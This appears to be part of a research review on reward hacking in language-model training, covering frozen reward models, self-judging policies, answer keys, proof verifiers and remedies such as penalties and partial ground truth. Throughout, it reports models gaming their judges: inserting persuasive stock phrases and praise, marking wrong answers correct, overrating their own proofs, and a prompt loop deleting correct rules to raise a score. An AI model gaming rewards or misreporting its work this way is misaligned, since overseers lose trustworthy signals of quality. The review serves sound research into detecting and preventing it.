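A fixed dataset cannot contain comparisons of habits the policy has not yet developed. The clearest evidence of this problem comes from reward models trained on preference data and then frozen. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, credit Gao, Schulman and Hilton with demonstrating the problem in language models in 2023. As the policy trained harder against a reward model, the reward model's score kept rising while true quality fell.

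More human data may not help if it covers the wrong subjects. Zhai and colleagues trained a reward model on the full set of helpfulness comparisons, then used it to train a policy on questions about baking and academic life. They report serious reward hacking. A reward model trained on only 2% of the comparisons gave better results on these subjects.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, found the same pattern in a much larger model, with 35 billion parameters. For counselling, the reward model was trained on about 30,000 examples based on clinical psychologists' judgments. The policy's score on an outside counselling test peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by the end of training. For creative writing, the reward model was trained on people's choices between stories, and the policy's outside score fell from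 58.9 to 54.8.

The policies had learned to repeat the same words across replies. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", compared with almost none at the start. Nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt asked for. Baldo and colleagues point out that starting one reply with "Okay" is harmless and becomes a problem only when most replies do it. A person comparing two replies cannot see how often a word appears in thousands of others, so ordinary preference pairs give little protection against this kind of repetition.

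A frozen reward model can also be less accurate than a self-supplied reward on the policy's own responses. Chen and colleagues trained a separate reward model on the UltraFeedback pairs and tested it on 500 pairs of Zephyr's responses. It matched GPT-4o's choices 62.4% of the time, compared with 69.8% for Zephyr's implicit reward. Fixed outside labels don't drift, but a model trained on them may still judge new text poorly.

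Developers can also overestimate a judge's accuracy if they test it on the examples they used to tune it. Wahi adjusted a judge's prompt to match ratings of code quality in 15 directories, and the judge agreed exactly with 80% of them. With the same prompt, it agreed with 51.9% of the ratings across all 54 directories. If the 54 included the original 15, the judge must have matched only 16 of the other 39 ratings, or 41%.

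Part of that drop may come from the labels. Senior engineers rated 15 of the directories, but a language model tuned to match the engineers rated the other 39. The judge may have overfit to its 15 examples, or the model's ratings may have differed from what the engineers would have given. Either way, agreement on the tuning examples poorly predicted agreement on the rest.

### Mistakes in the labels

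Fixed labels also preserve any mistakes in them. In one of Wahi's contract-review loops, a program converted reviewers' feedback into labels. When a certain piece of text was missing from a record, the program marked the clause as acceptable, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation.

One agreement lacked tax clauses it needed, and an AI agent correctly reported the omission. The scoring program counted this report as an error because its label for the agreement was wrong. The loop that revised the agent's instructions then deleted the tax rules from them to improve the score. This loop changed only a prompt, but training a model's parameters on the same label would have created the same incentive.

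Human raters can be inconsistent or biased. Baldo and colleagues cite research in which psychiatrists agreed poorly when rating language models' responses, even though they used the same criteria. Chen and colleagues suggest that raters' preference for long replies is a likely cause of length bias in preference training. If so, adding more human preference pairs could strengthen that bias.

A convincing wrong answer could also mislead a person. Someone reading quickly might accept "31 pictures" in the arithmetic problem that fooled Wang's judge. But people are not always easy to fool. In the essay experiment by Pan and colleagues, human graders rated the later rewrites as less improved than the model did, although nobody had trained the model to please the graders.

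With a fixed dataset, the policy can only exploit mistakes that raters have already made. If raters keep labeling its responses during training, the policy can also learn to write text that causes them to make new mistakes.

### Would fresh labels work better?

Fresh human labels would deal with the problem of new text, because people would judge what the policy currently writes. In iterative reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train the policy on the reward model, collect new preferences between the policy's responses, retrain the reward model on them, and repeat. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proposes a similar cycle to correct a handwritten reward.

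But this also gives the policy some influence over its future reward, because the reward model learns from the policy's responses. Gauthier and colleagues argue that this can lead to "alignment collapse", in which the policy moves towards poor responses that the reward model overrates, and retraining on those responses reinforces the reward model's errors.

In a simulation to test this, a "response" was a list of ten numbers, and one particular list had the highest true quality. The reward model was a small neural network that learned from the exact quality of each sampled response, so there were no labelling mistakes. The policy first moved towards the best response, then drifted away from it.

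The network received five new samples in each of 4,000 rounds and kept only the latest 50, so it trained on data from the last ten rounds and had no permanent set of earlier labels. Discarding older samples may have contributed to the drift, but Gauthier and colleagues emphasise the network's size. Collapse was especially likely when the network was too small to represent true quality, and a larger network could improve the results considerably.

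The proposed remedy lowers the reward of responses that the reward model seems to overrate. The simplest version uses the change in a response's score after the latest retraining. If the score fell from 0.8 to 0.6, the program subtracts a further amount, on the assumption that 0.6 is still too high. In the simulation, the policy reached the best response with a version of the method that could use the true quality.

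Gauthier and colleagues also tried the method on Llama-3.2-1B, using a frozen Llama model in place of human raters. A Qwen model then compared the resulting policies' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The version that used the stand-in rater when choosing responses beat standard iterative training by 440 wins to 256, though its access to more information may explain part of the advantage. The version without this access won by only 242 to 201, with 374 ties.

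Every method in these tests received fresh labels, so the tests do not show whether fresh labels are better than fixed ones. They also do not show that the remedy would work for a model that supplies its own reward. The correction relies on new labels to lower the scores of overrated responses, but a model that labels its own responses may repeat its mistake. The score would then not fall, and the program would have nothing to correct. Gauthier and colleagues leave self-rewarding models to future work.

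New training pairs can also fix known faults without making a reward model hard to exploit. Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 pairs to the counselling reward model's training data. In each pair, the preferred reply avoided the bad habits found in an earlier run, and the other showed at least one. A policy trained on the new reward model still improved on the outside test at first and then declined, mostly because it had learned to exploit different habits. A program selected these pairs using the old reward model's scores, so the experiment did not test whether fresh judgments from psychologists would have worked better.

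Baldo and colleagues had more success with a method called Dynalize, which keeps the human-trained reward model but adds penalties during training. Every five training steps, a separate language model reads a sample of the policy's responses, looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage, and can write a new penalty. Another model checks each response against the current list, and each match costs 0.5 points:

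r(x, y) = reward model's score − 0.5 · (number of penalties that apply)

At the end of training, the policy scored 3.80 on the counselling test with these penalties and 3.37 without them. On the writing test, it scored 60.5 with them and 54.8 without. The penalties are outside information that developers can update as the policy changes, although they come from language models rather than people. They also arrive late, so the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew just as it had without Dynalize until the list included a penalty for that habit.

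## Do answer keys and program checks make better anchors?

Answer keys and program checks seem to need much less outside data than preference pairs to stabilise self-rewarded training, at least on tasks that have a right answer. In one experiment, a model that graded its own mathematics learned to mark its wrong answers as correct. Supplying correct answers to 1% of the problems was enough to prevent this.

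An answer key remains useful when the policy develops new kinds of response, whereas fixed preference pairs give little guidance on them. If the key lists 41 as the answer to a problem, it can be used to grade every later response to that problem.

### Known answers for 1% of problems

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on GSM8K. After each solution, the training program asked the same model "Is the answer correct?" and read off p, the probability that it would reply "Yes". The reward was

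r(x, y) = log p

Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost matching that of a copy trained on the answer key. Some of this gain probably came from learning the required answer format.

Rentschler and Roberts then continued training long after accuracy levelled off. The reward kept rising while accuracy fell sharply, though the paper shows the timing and size of the fall only in a chart. The solutions filled with stock phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". In one problem, Danny has ordered $15 of food and needs $18 for free delivery, so the correct answer is $3 more. The model's solution began with the answer 12, gave the cost of the order as $18, and then wrote 18 − 18 + 12 = 12.

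A panel of four judges, made up of the policy and three frozen models from other families, did not prevent the collapse, but giving the judge the right answers to some of the problems did. The training program added these answers to the judge's prompt, and the policy did not see them while writing its solutions. Accuracy stayed stable when the judge had answers to 10% of the problems and fell only slightly when it had answers to 1%.

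### Why can so little be enough?

Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the known answers preserve the judge's notion of correctness. But their method trains only the solutions, not the verdicts, so the known answers can change the judge only through the parameters it shares with the policy. A more direct explanation is that a logarithmic reward penalizes a wrong answer very heavily when the judge has the right one.

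Suppose that a stock phrase leads to wrong answers but raises the probability of "Yes" from 0.95 to 0.99 when the judge doesn't know the answer. The reward then rises by 0.04. When the judge does know the answer, suppose that the probability is 0.99 for a right answer and 0.001 for a wrong one, so a wrong answer costs 6.9. If a share g of the problems have known answers, the phrase raises the average reward only if

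(1 − g) · 0.04 > g · 6.9

which requires g to be below about 0.6%. Known answers for 1% of problems therefore make the phrase a losing strategy. If the reward were p instead of log p, a wrong answer would cost only 0.99, and about 4% of problems would need known answers.

The result also depends on how the training program scales rewards. Rentschler and Roberts subtract each group's average reward but, unlike standard GRPO, do not divide by the standard deviation. If half the responses in every group used the phrase, division would turn both the gain of 0.04 and the loss of 6.9 into a gap of 2. Each checked problem would then offset only one unchecked problem, so half the problems would need known answers. They left out the division for another reason and did not test its effect on collapse.

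The policy also cannot tell which problems the judge has answers for, so it cannot save the stock phrase for the others.

In the DICE experiments, by contrast, results fell in the third round even when half of Zephyr's training pairs were old. The tasks and training methods differ too much for a direct comparison, and the 1% result comes from one small model on school mathematics.

One weakness of an answer key is that it checks only the final answer. In another experiment, Rentschler and Roberts put the right answer in the policy's prompt during training and a random one in its place during testing. Policies trained on the key, or on the question "Is the answer correct?", learned to justify whatever number they saw. One solution correctly counted 366 downloads, then changed one month's figure from 126 to 300 to reach the supplied answer of 540. Training with a question about whether the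 solution followed logically kept accuracy above 80% in this test, so a self-judge can add a check on reasoning that an answer key lacks.

### Which reward did the Countdown runs use?

He and colleagues tested whether a model could check its own work on Countdown, the number puzzle that Simonds and colleagues also used. They trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 4,000 puzzles. They had the model write an arithmetic expression, then used a second prompt to have it check the numbers and the result and return "True" or "False".

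The paper is ambiguous about where the reward came from. It mentions a ground-truth scoring program "for reward score computation", but later calls the model's own verdict the proxy reward used during training. If the program had supplied the reward, reward accuracy (the reward's agreement with the true score) would have been 100% throughout, but it dipped around step 200. The model's verdicts were therefore almost certainly the reward, while the program measured the results and supplied the reward for a separate comparison run.

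He et al. attribute the dip in reward accuracy to the policy exploiting its own judge. Accuracy then recovered and stayed above 50%, while the true score kept rising. Both models also did better than copies trained on a certainty reward.

The rising true score is better evidence of success than the recovery in reward accuracy. If the policy solves 55% of the puzzles, a judge that accepts every answer has a reward accuracy of 55%. Reward accuracy can therefore recover as the policy improves, even if the judge is no better.

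The method's results also depended on the model and the prompt. The smaller base model improved with only one of two checking prompts, the one that set out a strict series of checks and told the model not to look for its own solution. A version trained to follow instructions improved with both prompts, from above 60% accuracy to over 80%.

He and colleagues class self-verification as an external reward because checking a Countdown answer is much easier than finding one. It is not an external anchor as defined here, because the policy produces the verdict. They argue that a checker for arithmetic or code stays equally reliable however sophisticated the policy's output becomes. That is reasonable to expect of a program, but the dip suggests it does not hold when a model does the same check.

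### Adding a check to a judge's score

A developer can also apply a judge and an outside check to the same response. *AudioRSI* (2026) does this with models that reason about sound. The policy compares its responses in pairs, and each response earns 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Its total reward is

r(x, y) = outcome reward + α · (average result of its comparisons)

The outcome reward depends on the answer, and the comparisons separate good from poor reasoning among responses with the same outcome. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, a right response outscores a wrong one for any α below 1, however convincing the wrong one is.

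Comparing responses in pairs also prevents the self-judge's average score from rising. Each win for one response is a loss for the other, so the average is always 0.5 if the order of the two responses doesn't affect the verdict. But a persuasive phrase can spread because responses that contain it beat those that don't. Anyone watching for a rise in the average score would then miss the change.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model trained to predict how a computer system will respond to an action, such as the text a terminal will display after a command. A language model judge scored each prediction on five qualities, for a total of 5 to 25 points. The trained model learned to insert praise such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which raised its score without making the prediction more accurate. The paper does not describe the judge as a copy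 of the trained model, so this may not be a self-supplied reward, but a model judging itself could reward the same habit.

The developers used three remedies together. Where executable checks were available, a program scored each prediction either 0 or 25, and the developers combined the judge's scores with the program's in a ratio of 9 to 1. They also told the judge to require an exact match for predictable content, and they gave it only the prediction, not the policy's reasoning.

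They say the program provided a stable check, but do not report how much each remedy contributed. If 9 to 1 is the weighting within a single reward, the program alone may have been too weak to offset the gain from praise. Praise that raised the judge's average mark by one point out of five would add 4.5 points to the total, while failing the program's check would subtract only 2.5. The other remedies probably mattered too.

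In another version, the judge saw the real system's response and chose which of two predictions was closer to it. Even with the right answer available, training was slow because the reward was only 0 or 1, and the judge's choice was unstable when both predictions were plausible.

### Expert scores for mathematical proofs

Ordinary written proofs have no final number to compare with an answer key. For *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek therefore had mathematicians score each proof 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it had minor gaps, and 0 if it had a fatal flaw. They then trained a model called a verifier to predict these scores. The scores are human judgments of whether a proof is valid, not of which of two proofs a reader prefers.

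A verifier could predict the right score while inventing faults to justify it, so the experts also graded its written analyses. The team used those grades to train a meta-verifier, which checks whether the reported faults are real. Adding the meta-verifier's grade to the verifier's reward raised the average quality of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the meta-verifier itself.

The verifier then supplied the reward for a policy that writes proofs. When the policy wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to claim success even if the verifier easily found mistakes. The team changed the reward to

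r = 0.76 · s + 0.24 · (1 − |s′ − s|) · m

where s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the policy's own score, and m is the grade for the policy's written analysis. The table assumes that the analysis earns full marks (m = 1).

| Verifier's score | Reward if the policy claims a perfect proof | Reward if the policy's score matches the verifier's |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
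| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In Africa and Ting's experiment, a policy could earn the full reward by grading every answer 1. With this formula, grading a worthless proof 1 earns nothing, and admitting the failure earns 0.24.

The outside information became less direct as training went on. For the last two rounds, an automated process replaced the experts. It generated many analyses of each new proof and labelled the proof correct if none of them contained a fault that the meta-verification confirmed. This works well for faults that the verifier sometimes detects. If one analysis has a 10% chance of finding a fault, 64 independent analyses will all miss it only about 0.1% of the time. But if the verifier can never detect a kind of fault, more analyses do not help, and the flawed proof enters the training data labelled as correct. The team reports that the automated labels agreed well with expert judgments,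 but gives no figure.

Experts also graded the finished model's competition proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. These results are strong evidence that the verifier did not reward proofs only for looking convincing. But the results also depended on a large search, which began with 64 proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each proof, so they do not measure the effect of training alone.

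### Training a critic on checkable tasks

*Kimi K2* describes Moonshot AI's 2025 model of the same name, which has about a trillion parameters. The system uses program checks for tasks such as mathematics. For tasks that a program cannot check, such as writing a research report, the model judges its own responses by comparing them in pairs according to rubrics.

Kimi K2's developers first trained its critic on preference datasets, then refined it during reinforcement learning with results from checkable tasks, according to an online summary also titled *Kimi K2*. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a set of technical notes, describes this refinement as grounding the critic's subjective judgments in objective performance. The online summary says people wrote some of the critic's rubrics. The rubrics forbid opening praise and self-justification, according to a tutorial by the cloud company DigitalOcean.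 These rules target much the same habit that appeared in Qwen-AgentWorld.

*Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) gives a more detailed example of training a critic on program results. Its critic reads the requirements and source code for a web page and, without running the code, judges which requirements the page meets. Training compares these judgments with the results of browser tests. The accuracy measure gives equal weight to the critic's accuracy on requirements the page meets and its accuracy on those the page violates. If pages meet 90% of their requirements, a critic that approves everything is right 90% of the time but scores 50% on this measure. This discourages the tendency to say "Yes" that the policy exploited in the GSM8K experiment.

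### Thirty minutes of human driving

A small amount of human data can also help when it records how people behave rather than facts or preferences. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained a driving policy in a simulator where copies of the policy drove all the vehicles. The policy did not supply its own reward. The simulator gave it 1 for reaching the destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. With this reward alone, the policy learned to drive fast and squeeze through narrow gaps.

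To make the main policy drive more like a person, they trained a second policy to imitate recorded human driving, froze it, and added a KL penalty for departing from it. The second policy learned from human driving that the main policy never saw, so it contains outside information, unlike the reference policy in most language-model training. The table shows how the main policy performed among vehicles that replayed recorded human journeys.

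| Human driving data | Collisions caused by the policy | All collisions | Safe arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 97.6% |

Training on 30 minutes of human driving, alongside more than 60 years of simulated driving, cut the policy's at-fault collisions by two-thirds. With only ten minutes of human driving, total collisions rose and fewer journeys ended safely. The replayed vehicles could not react to the policy, so the results may not carry over to real roads. On 200 especially difficult scenarios, the policies trained with human data caused collisions 2.1% to 2.8% of the time.

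So little human data could suffice partly because the simulator already supplied reliable information about success. The recordings only had to steer the policy towards one of many ways to reach a destination safely. An imitation-based model that Cornelisse and colleagues trained on the same 30 minutes of data caused collisions in 12.5% of scenarios. The study suggests that a little human data can teach a policy human conventions when another source defines success, but it does not show that so little data could correct a wrong reward.

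### Does honesty carry over to tasks that nobody can check?

Kimi K2's design assumes that a critic trained on checkable tasks will also judge better on tasks that no program can check. This is plausible because the critic uses the same parameters for both kinds of task. Training that makes empty self-praise less common in mathematics may also make it less common in reports.

In the GSM8K experiment, the policy could not tell checked problems from unchecked ones, but a policy can easily tell a mathematics problem from a request for a poem. It could therefore learn to answer mathematics problems honestly while still writing poems to persuade the judge. If checks never apply to poems, g is zero for them in the earlier calculation, and any phrase that impresses the judge increases the expected reward. The 1% result therefore gives little reason to expect that checks on one kind of task will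 prevent reward hacking on another.

DeepSeek's experience also suggests that a model trained to judge proofs does not automatically judge its own honestly. Its proof-writing policies started from the parameters of the verifier, which had been trained to find faults in proofs. If the policy that overrated its own proofs also started this way, it had that training but still failed to report faults in its own work until the team rewarded it for doing so.

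Rentschler and Roberts offer some evidence in the other direction. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 1,600 reading questions, using both an answer key and the model's own judgment of whether the passage supported the answer. They then tested it on 300 questions from FaithEval, where the passages contradict common knowledge and the right answer is whatever the passage states.

| Training reward | New questions from the training datasets | FaithEval |
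|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8% | 28.2% |
| Answer key | 62.1% | 61.8% |
| Answer key and self-judge | 57.0% | 70.4% |

The self-judge made the model worse at the kinds of questions it had trained on but better at following an unfamiliar passage. A habit of relying on the text had carried over to a new dataset. All these tasks involve reading a passage and have known answers, so the result does not show whether honesty would carry over to creative writing or advice.

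Even a perfectly honest critic would need more than factual training for such tasks. Training on checkable problems might help it detect when a report misquotes a source, but would not teach it which of two accurate reports is clearer or which of two stories is more moving. Developers still need human preferences for those judgments, and an answer key cannot correct the biases in those preferences.
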